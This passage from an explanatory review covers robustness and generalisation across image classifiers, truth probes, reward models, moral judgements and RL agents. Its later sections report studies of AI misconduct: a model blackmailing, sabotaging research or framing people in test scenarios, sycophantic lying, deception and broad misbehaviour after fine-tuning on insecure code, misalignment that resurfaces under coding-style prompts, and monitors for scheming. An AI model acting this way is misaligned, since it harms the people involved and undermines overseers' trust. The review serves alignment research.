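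Adversarially trained networks did well against attacks similar to those in their training, but networks given infant-like training were about twice as accurate when random pixels turned black or white. Infant-like training also took less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training. Lu and colleagues count this random noise as an attack, but it is closer to a natural shift because it isn't chosen to fool the network. The result therefore supports the claim that adversarial training protects against a narrow set of changes more strongly than the claim that infant-like training can replace it.

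*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports a related method for learning from videos, in which colour and sharpness improve over time as they do for infants. The method also made networks more robust to corrupted images, but this is easier than resisting an attacker.

### Many versions of one image

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also took inspiration from human sight. People see an object as a stream of changing images, since their eyes keep moving and only the centre of their view is sharp. Standard training, by contrast, pairs a single still image with a label. The researchers therefore gave their network several versions of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with added noise and small changes in position, contrast and colour.

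The method also used the network's earlier layers. When an altered image of a dog made the whole network output "car", those layers often still contained enough information to identify a dog. The method combined the layers' predictions so that no single layer dominated. Without any adversarial training, it seemed to reach robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The first figure was close to that of the best adversarially trained models of the time, and the second was higher than any of theirs.

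A more thorough evaluation found much less robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained models with the published code and first repeated the standard test, which gave 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Attacks designed for this defence reduced those figures to 11% and 14%. These figures correct an earlier version of the evaluation, in which Fort found that the attacks had been allowed to make changes that were too large. The evaluation covered only models without adversarial training, so it does not apply directly to the higher scores that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported after adding some.

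Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a better attack might lower it. This also applies to the results from Lu and colleagues, who used standard attacks. Zhang and colleagues warn that comparisons with human vision can help people think of defences but are not reliable evidence that a defence works. They say that stronger attacks have eventually broken every defence supported only by experiments, except those based on adversarial training.

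Random variation can give some protection through methods designed for that purpose, such as randomised smoothing, which Zhang and colleagues mention. Developers train a network on noisy images, then combine its answers for many noisy copies of each new image, often around 1,000. This gives a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an image are unlikely to alter the answer. The guarantee depends on how the method combines the answers, so it does not extend to networks that have only been trained on varied images.

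### People can be swayed too

People also seem vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes to images, so human vision does not prove that complete robustness is possible. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a 2023 study in which Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo adversarially trained image networks, then searched for limited changes to images that would make the networks classify them differently. People who viewed the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds often changed their answers too. Random changes of the same size did not affect their answers.

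The changes were small compared with the difference between two photographs, but larger than those in the usual tests of networks. The study measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. On this measure, two typical ImageNet photographs differ by about 130, and the largest changes measured 30. Changing every value in such a photograph by 8 steps out of 255 would measure about 12. People are therefore still much harder to fool than ordinary networks.

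The network the attacker uses to design the changes also matters. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, images designed to fool ordinary networks had misled people only when they had little time to look. Images designed to fool adversarially trained networks misled people more easily, and in some cases extra time did not help. Adversarial training had apparently made the networks rely on more of the features that people use, so an attacker who reversed those features could change a person's answer too.

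## Concepts of truth and quality inside language models

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The text expresses the same ideas in many ways, so the model could in principle form concepts that stay the same when the wording changes, much as a face network learns to recognise one person in many photographs. Researchers have looked for such concepts of truth, quality and moral fault. These are harder to test than face recognition because someone has to judge whether a reworded sentence still means the same thing, whereas a new photograph of a woman still shows the same woman.

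### Reading truth from a model's representations

Researchers build a probe for truth in three steps.

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. They run each statement through the language model and record its representation h at one layer, usually at the final full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. They find the weights w that best predict the labels from these representations.

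The probe estimates the probability that a statement is true as σ(w · h), where w · h is the sum of the numbers in the representation h, weighted by w, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1. The language model does not change. Researchers call w a truth direction.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe separates true statements from false ones well but ranks the false ones above the true ones.

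A probe might find a pattern in almost any long list of numbers, so *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included a control. The researchers trained probes on one of Meta's Llama models, using statements about animals, then repeated this after replacing the model's weights with random ones. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, so the information came from what the model had learned.

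### Affirmative and negated statements

Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler investigated why in *Truth is Universal* (2024). According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), Bürger and colleagues proposed that models represent truth along two directions. One separates true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated. The other also separates them, but it reverses for negated statements.

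On a graph with the general direction running from left to right and the reversing direction from bottom to top, true statements are always on the right. Affirmative statements go from false at the bottom left to true at the top right, and negated statements go from false at the top left to true at the bottom right, so the two kinds form an X. The table gives made-up positions and the scores from two probes.

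| Statement | Position | Score with weights (1, 3) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements will give more weight to the second number, because that number separates those statements best. With weights of (1, 3), the probe misclassifies every negated statement. In a training set with both kinds, the second number is misleading half the time, so the probe learns not to use it. Adding more affirmative statements would not reduce the second number's weight, just as more photographs of Anna with the same hairstyle would not have reduced the weight of hair.

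Poulis and colleagues found that the problem also depends on the layer being probed. In layers 4 to 10 of a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, the two directions were about equally strong. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated, and probes trained on the same affirmative statements transferred well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property. For this task, a researcher could get a transferable probe either by varying the training statements or by using a later layer.

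How well a probe generalizes also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in the weakest models and succeeded on all six in the most capable one, which had 70 billion weights. But Bao and colleagues set a low bar for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance. They also read the 8-billion-weight model at layer 12, so its failures on two topics may partly reflect the choice of layer.

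### How far truth probes generalise

Statements differ in more ways than negation. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a probe on a single popular collection of questions and answers. It classified 82% of new answers from that collection correctly, but averaged only 54% on eight other collections, where guessing would get 50%. They then trained probes on 41 collections covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight, which came from three kinds of task not used in training. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% when they asked the language model whether each answer was correct.

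This study separates the effect of variety from the effect of sample size unusually well. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added kinds of task, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. A simple probe gains little from more examples of the same kind. Even so, 70% accuracy is far too low for a dependable lie detector.

Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts transferred to negated facts and pairs of facts, but not to harder statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the failure. A probe trained on such statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the model's activations contained some information about their truth that the probes trained on simple facts had missed. Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each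 statement also changed the truth directions considerably.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. For ethics, "true" statements described behaviour that people generally accept as right, such as telling a jury the correct information. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but they did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

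A probe trained on every kind of example at once, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them, which shows that a shared direction exists. But the test used new examples of kinds already in the training set, so it does not show that the probe would detect a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that "coverage is never guaranteed".

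They also tested whether the model used these directions to answer questions. In a smaller Llama model, they shifted the internal values along each direction and measured how strongly the model favoured correct answers over incorrect ones. Shifting along directions specific to one kind of truth usually increased this preference slightly, while shifting along the general direction slightly reduced it. A probe can therefore detect truth from a pattern that has little to do with how the model chooses its answers.

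### Truth or obedience

Developers train language models both to tell the truth and to follow instructions, so true answers are usually obedient too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether probes can distinguish truth from obedience. In one test, the instructions required the answer to 7 + 6 to be in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets, "(13)", and the incorrect one was in square brackets, "[11]".

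The researchers also tested probes on role-play. Three language models played 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an ordinary assistant, even if it suited the character. One of the three models also screened all the answers, and one of the researchers then checked them by hand. In the stricter version of the test, true and false answers followed the same instruction to play the character, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the instruction.

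| Training data for the probe | AUROC, role-play | AUROC, truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated statements | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Affirmative and negated statements, plus answers to questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first probe had learned from the mixture that solved the problem of negation, yet it nearly always ranked the obedient falsehood above the disobedient truth. The second had the largest training set of the eight existing probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, and it did even worse. Their own probe succeeded because its additional examples made obedience a bad guide to truth. (It also learned from one more topic, the symbols of chemical elements.)

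The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to break that link. The role-play result is better evidence of generalisation because the probe was never trained on characters, although truth and obedience also conflict in role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other misleading cues remain.

### When the representation itself is fragile

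A better training set for the probe helps only if the language model represents truth consistently. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether models do this by altering statements with typos, odd punctuation, unusual word order, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a probe could not fail merely because its training data lacked that kind of change.

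The probes still got worse as the text became less like what the models had probably seen in training, in all four model families and even on questions the model had answered correctly. The topics where the probes declined least were not those with the most training text, so Haller and colleagues suggest that simply adding more text may not be enough. However, software altered the text, and a heavily garbled or badly translated sentence may no longer have a clear meaning, so some of the decline could be reasonable.

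### Teaching a reward model that paraphrases are equal

A reward model scores the quality of each answer. Developers often train one on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people have marked the answer they prefer. If the preferred answer scores r₁ and the other scores r₂, the loss is −ln σ(r₁ − r₂). For scores of 2 and 1, the loss is about 0.31, and it rises to about 1.31 if the scores are reversed. When people have rated answers individually, developers can instead train the model to predict the ratings.

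Reward models can learn shortcuts as well, such as scoring longer answers higher because people often preferred them in the training data. This matters more than it would for an ordinary classifier, because developers use the scores to select another model's answers or to train that model. Both uses favour high-scoring answers, including those that exploit the shortcut.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, measured how well reward models handle changes that should not affect which of two answers is better. They altered RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typos, added quotation marks and renamed variables in code. All ten leading reward models they tested became substantially less accurate. In the mathematics questions, the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. When the researchers swapped the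 formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

To make a reward model sturdier, they had a language model paraphrase every answer in a set of rated answers. They then trained the reward model to minimise the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

Here x is the prompt, y the original answer, ỹ its paraphrase, s the human rating and R the reward model's score. The first term keeps scores close to the ratings, and the second penalises different scores for an answer and its paraphrase. The researchers usually set α to 10. Suppose people rated an answer 4, and the model scores it 3.8 and its paraphrase 3.0. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.64 = 6.4, so training mainly pushes the two scores together.

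| Kind of task | Ordinary model, original inputs | Ordinary model, altered inputs | Paraphrase-trained model, original inputs | Paraphrase-trained model, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The drop in accuracy from altering the inputs roughly halved for both kinds of chat. This was partly because accuracy on the original inputs fell, but accuracy on the altered inputs also rose by three to four percentage points in every category except safety. On safety, the new model was less accurate on both the original and altered inputs, perhaps because the rated answers did not specifically cover safety.

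The benefit extended to changes other than paraphrasing, for which the drop shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points in chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 in reasoning. Oddly, the drop for paraphrases barely changed in difficult chat (from 6.6 to 6.4 points) and grew slightly in reasoning (from 4.9 to 5.5). The extra term may have made scores less sensitive to surface changes in general without teaching the model much about which sentences mean the same thing.

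Wu and colleagues also trained a model on the same paraphrases as ordinary additional examples, each with the original answer's rating. This model's drop in chat was 12.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the ordinary model and 7.9 for the model with the extra term. Linking each answer to its paraphrase seems to help more than just adding examples, much as people learned faces better when they knew which photographs belonged together. But setting α to 10 also gives the paraphrases more influence on training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the link.

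The researchers generated 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They also trained a language model on answers chosen this way. In both cases the sturdier reward model led to better answers, winning up to 59% of comparisons with the ordinary one. The language model that judged these comparisons had also written the paraphrases, so its judgments may have reflected some of the preferences it had introduced through them. Apart from some small manual checks, nobody verified that the paraphrases kept their meaning.

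*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applies similar training to the classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies reward models that score a recorded attempt at a task against a written instruction. Averaging the scores for several paraphrases of the instruction only partly solved the problem of inconsistent scores, while training the model to score paraphrases alike improved both consistency and accuracy.

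### Moral verdicts on the same case

Researchers have more evidence about how consistent models' moral judgements are than about whether varied training helps. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to decide who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, both or neither. They then changed either the story or the way they asked for a verdict.

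| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (disagreement among three identical runs) | 8.3% |
| A minor detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view or style | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain itself before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions came in a separate message before the story | 22.5% |
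| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Minor edits had no more effect than asking again. Retelling the story had a much larger effect, and over half of the changes in verdict caused by editing a story altered whether the narrator was to blame. A language model wrote the new versions, and two people who checked 100 of them agreed that all 100 preserved the central conflict. However, the retellings also removed the forum's jargon and sometimes changed the closing question, so point of view may not be the only cause. The last figure in the table is less certain than the others because the researchers had to infer a verdict from open-ended advice.

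Models designed to reason at length before answering still changed their verdicts in 19.4% of comparisons when van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied how they asked for a verdict. Verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases, such as those where the model had initially blamed nobody, and most stable where it had blamed the other party.

A changed verdict can be justified. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that people's moral judgements also shift with how an outcome is described, how emotional a case is and how close the people involved are. A retelling might reasonably lead a reader to infer something new about the narrator. A verdict that changes because the instructions moved to another message is much harder to justify. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reduced the scope for legitimate disagreement by telling models which ethical theory to apply. The models were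 still inconsistent across closely related versions of a case, in up to 78% of comparisons in the most extreme settings. The study used only a few scenarios.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested whether training for consistency helps. A model learned to argue about moral questions using rewards based on its own scoring. After training, it kept its verdicts when the order of presentation changed. But when it heard the same conflict from each side, it still agreed with whoever was telling the story 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training. Four carefully chosen examples in the prompt reduced this to 26.8% without any training, while random examples left it at 48.8%. Paraphrase training had made reward models more robust to other kinds of change, but here consistency under reordering did not carry over to a change of narrator. Reordering a case doesn't change either side's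 account, so a model can become consistent under reordering without learning to discount the narrator's slant.

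## Training agents and language models on varied examples of a goal or value

A language model that judges moral cases consistently could still behave badly when it has to act, so researchers have also tested whether varied training changes what a system does. Some of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its weights to earn more. Even a correct reward can leave the goal ambiguous, because pursuing any of several goals may earn the same reward in every training case.

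### A coin at the end of the level

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent, a network that chooses the moves, starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. After training an agent on 100,000 such levels, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

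The coin had almost no influence on the agent's route. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins. A program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, and the agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters.

Koch and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. As this share rose, agents ran past the coin less often. A reader commenting on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) estimated from the chart that moving the coin in 2% of levels cut these failures to a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often, perhaps because the task was harder to learn.

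The large effect of randomizing the coin in just 2% of levels is surprising, because an agent that ignored the coin would lose very little reward. In 1,000 training levels, only 20 would have a randomly placed coin. An agent that always ran to the end would still get about 12 of those coins by accident, so it would miss only 8 rewards. In the cow example, a few misleading backgrounds were not enough because shape was also an imperfect cue. The coin, however, always marks the reward, so following it is the best strategy no matter how rarely it moves. The only question is whether losing so few rewards is enough for the agent to learn that strategy.

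Varying the coins' positions can also help when those positions don't cover the whole level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. Most of the test positions were outside the training range, so the agent had learned more than where coins appeared in training.

Sometimes nothing in the training data shows which goal is correct. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always chose the star. This was a failure if the developers wanted gems, but the training had rewarded colour and shape equally. In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened with a key. When keys were scarce in training, agents learned to collect keys, and they kept collecting them when there were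 far more than they could use.

A later version of the study found that two parts of the CoinRun agent had learned different wrong goals. The part that estimates future reward gave its highest values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The part that chooses moves had learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached that point.

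### Finding the levels that matter

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested much smaller shares of informative levels, from 0.001% to 10%, in three maze games. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third resembles the game with keys and chests. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents in the corner and keys games pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the dish game, 1% was enough. The 2% figure from CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every game.

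The researchers also proved that ordinary training can teach an agent the wrong goal if the informative levels are rare enough. Training finds a strategy whose average reward is close to the best possible, but not equal to it. If the share of informative levels is smaller than this gap in reward, an agent can fail in all of them and still count as nearly optimal.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most to gain. They measure this by regret:

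regret in a level = best achievable average reward − the agent's average reward

Suppose the best possible score is 0.9 in every maze, and a mouse that always runs to the corner scores 0.9 when the cheese is there and 0.1 when it is elsewhere. Its regret is 0 in the first kind of maze and 0.8 in the second. If the second kind makes up 1% of the mazes, average regret is only 0.008, which training could easily fail to correct. A second program that searches for high regret will pick those mazes repeatedly, until ignoring the cheese produces a high average regret.

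In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried trained agents to pursue the right goal when 1% of levels were informative. The strongest method worked in all three games even at 0.001%, but it needed the exact value of the best achievable reward, which can rarely be calculated outside simple games. When one method had to estimate the best achievable reward in the game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

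Like adversarial training, this approach uses an opponent to choose the variation, so the developer does not have to know the shortcut in advance. But it needs a correct reward in the unusual levels. A program can easily check whether a mouse has reached the cheese, but people may disagree about what a model should do in an unusual moral case.

Armstrong and colleagues used varied levels without any reward. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, and their proprietary program, ACE, used this experience to identify two goals that both fit the original training: reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could then resolve the ambiguity with a single choice between pictures of the two goals. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of new levels. The program has to find the right pair of goals first, which may be much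 harder outside a simple game.

### Training on near copies of the test

Anthropic has tested how well different kinds of training generalize in its language model, Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) used three fictional situations in which the model works with some independence and can achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of runs on average.

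The researchers first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on situations very similar to the test. They used about 10,000 transcripts, totaling about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words), in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The rate of misconduct fell only to 15%.

They then had a model write new responses to such situations, with added instructions to think about ethics, avoid deception and respect human decisions. They removed the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every transcript, but it now tended to explain its values instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave.

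The third dataset was much less like the test. In its conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. For example, a security specialist at a power grid asks whether to let automatic defences cut off more of the network without human approval. The assistant discusses the risks and leaves the decision to the people responsible.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the three test situations |
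|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar situations. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on near copies of the test did not reduce misconduct on the audit. The last two models in the table could not have been told apart using the original test alone.

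Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near copies of the test and almost never blackmailed. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on such copies. These models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Variety or reasons

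The advice dataset was broad as well as different from the test. To make it, Claude listed principles from its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) and invented several kinds of situation for each. The experiments point more strongly to the reasoning in the answers than to this variety as the cause of the result.

Two comparisons support this. The training transcripts in the second and third rows of the table covered the same kind of situation, and the assistant always behaved well in them. Adding ethical reasoning to the transcripts reduced misconduct from 15% to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of these measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

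The other comparison comes from the advice dataset. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote every answer to fit the constitution better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misconduct was 19%, only slightly below the 22% without any further training. The situations were as varied as before, so varied situations helped little without good answers. Leaving out an earlier step, which improved the users' questions, made almost no difference.

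Including reasons in the examples may help because good behaviour alone is consistent with many different rules. If an assistant finds evidence of an affair in someone's email and does not use it for blackmail, it might be following a rule against harming people, a rule against mentioning private emails or a habit of sticking to its assigned task. Varied examples can rule out the wrong explanations one at a time. If the assistant also says why blackmail is wrong, it identifies the relevant feature directly, so training may need fewer examples. Reasons would then replace some of the variety, much as telling students that a pack of photographs showed two women helped them group the pictures correctly.

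Variety may still help when the examples include reasons. The advice dataset did far better per token than similar situations with reasoning, perhaps partly because it was broader. But it also had rewritten answers and put the user in the dilemma instead of the assistant. A cleaner test would train one model on a narrow set of dilemmas and another on a broad set of the same size, with equally good reasoning in both, then compare the models on the audit.

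### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that contained no demonstrations for the assistant to copy. They began with a model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant and trained it on documents about Claude's constitution, written in the style of blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and so on. They added fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, then taught the model to hold ordinary conversations. A large set of such documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. (The starting model was different, so this result is not comparable with those in the table.)

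The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers wrote many of the stories to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but they say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work as well.

Larger collections of documents gave better results, up to about 350 million tokens. Variety probably grew with size, because Claude planned the documents as a hundred types with many subtypes each. The researchers believe the range of formats helped. But they did not compare a few kinds of document with many at the same total length, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of size. It also cannot separate the effect of variety from that of explanation, because the documents gave reasons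 for good behaviour.

Their most direct test of variety used reinforcement learning. The original training tasks covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) or none. The researchers kept the users' requests the same, wrote longer and more varied system prompts, and added descriptions of available tools that were never useful for the task. When they mixed these versions with the simple ones, the model improved faster on the test situations. The effect was small but statistically significant.

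This is good evidence that varying the setting can help even when the requests stay the same. However, the model also had tools in the test situations, so the new tasks were more like the test as well as more varied. Some of the new system prompts also described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request, which may have made the tasks harder and more instructive.

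Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that in those scenarios the model relied less on the character it had learned in safety training and more on stories about AI from its earlier training. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so a robust concept of harm should not depend on it.

### Narrow training that spreads

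Training on bad examples in one area can affect a model's behavior in others, even though the effects of training on a few good examples may not spread. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers that contained code with security flaws. The models then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

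*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives an example from the training data. A user asks for help with a program that should fetch data only from approved addresses. The assistant completes the code without mentioning that its check also accepts some lookalike addresses, which an attacker could register.

The effect disappeared when the code was secure. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), it also disappeared when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes, which gave the assistant a legitimate reason to write flawed code. Like the results from *Teaching Claude Why*, this suggests that what a model learns from an action depends on the reason the surrounding text implies for it.

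*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training on insecure code raised misconduct by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 points on a general test of alignment. Other models are less susceptible, and the paper cites a study that found no effect in one of them.

Training on flawed code changes a model's behaviour well beyond code, while training on good behaviour in near copies of a test does not spread as widely, and the reason is not obvious. One explanation, which *Follow the Gradient* attributes to a 2026 study, is that a network learns to be bad in general more easily than it learns to be bad only at code. The general solution has a lower loss and is more stable. If so, the wide effect comes from what the model learned earlier, and the new examples only need to activate it.

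Greater variety in bad examples might make a bad trait spread further, for the same reason that variety in good examples should help a good trait spread. Researchers can test this by comparing a few examples repeated many times with many different ones, but they have to control for how well each model learns its examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that misconduct usually increased as the training loss fell. A model can memorise a few repeated examples quickly, so models trained for the same number of steps may still differ in how well they have learned their data.

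The particular examples matter too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing a fifth of the bad examples could lower misconduct by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed. Two datasets of the same size could therefore have quite different effects for reasons unrelated to their variety.

Superficial features of the text can also affect the results. In the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo the damage almost immediately. But when the researchers evened out a surface difference in the data without changing the data's meaning, the model again went through repeated cycles of getting worse and better. They recommend that future studies control for features such as answer length.

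### Good examples that hide the bad ones

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested whether mixing in good examples stops bad behaviour from spreading. The training data combined insecure code with ordinary conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. The mixture seemed to work on the usual test questions. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

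The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that resembled the coding examples. GPT-4o behaved badly again, and did so more often when its training data had contained more insecure code. The training set had become more varied, but all the bad examples were about code and none of the good ones were. The model could therefore learn to behave badly only in that setting. CLIP may have learned a similar shortcut when it was trained on sketches of only some categories.

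The reasoning in the cow example implies that the developer would also need examples of good behaviour in the coding format, so that the format no longer predicted bad behaviour. A test that uses only ordinary questions would not reveal the problem.

### Broader safety data

Broader training data has had mixed effects on monitors, which are separate models that read conversations and flag misconduct. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) added examples of other kinds of misconduct to a monitor's training data and tested it on kinds it had not seen. The additions consistently helped monitors detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its overseers, but for some other kinds of misconduct they made no difference or made detection worse. The additions increased the amount of data as well as its variety, so variety alone might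 have helped even less. Monitors only have to recognise misconduct, so these results do not show how the same data would change a model's own behaviour.

Experiments on values often keep the variety of training examples constant. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trained models on 66 values separately, using 5,000 conversations from 100 subject areas for each value. Researchers can therefore compare values under similar conditions, but they can't tell whether 100 subject areas work better than ten.

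*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a design that does vary the diversity of answers while keeping the prompts the same. It paired one set of harmful requests with four sets of safe answers. The first set repeated a single refusal sentence, the second used ten, the third had answers written for each request, and the fourth rewrote those answers in ten styles, such as witty or poetic. Comparing the first two sets isolates the effect of varying a refusal's wording fairly well. In the third set, the answers also respond to the particular request, so any benefit could come from better content. Because all four sets use the same requests, the design cannot show whether a model learns more about harm from a wider range of situations.

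## Whether faces are a fair model for human values

Researchers have few direct experiments on how well networks learn values, so some argue by analogy with faces, which networks already learn well. The argument began as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who claimed in 2009 that value is "fragile". He argued that anyone who writes down what people want will probably forget something, and that a powerful system pursuing the incomplete description could create a worthless future. If the description left out boredom, for instance, people might relive the same perfect moment forever.

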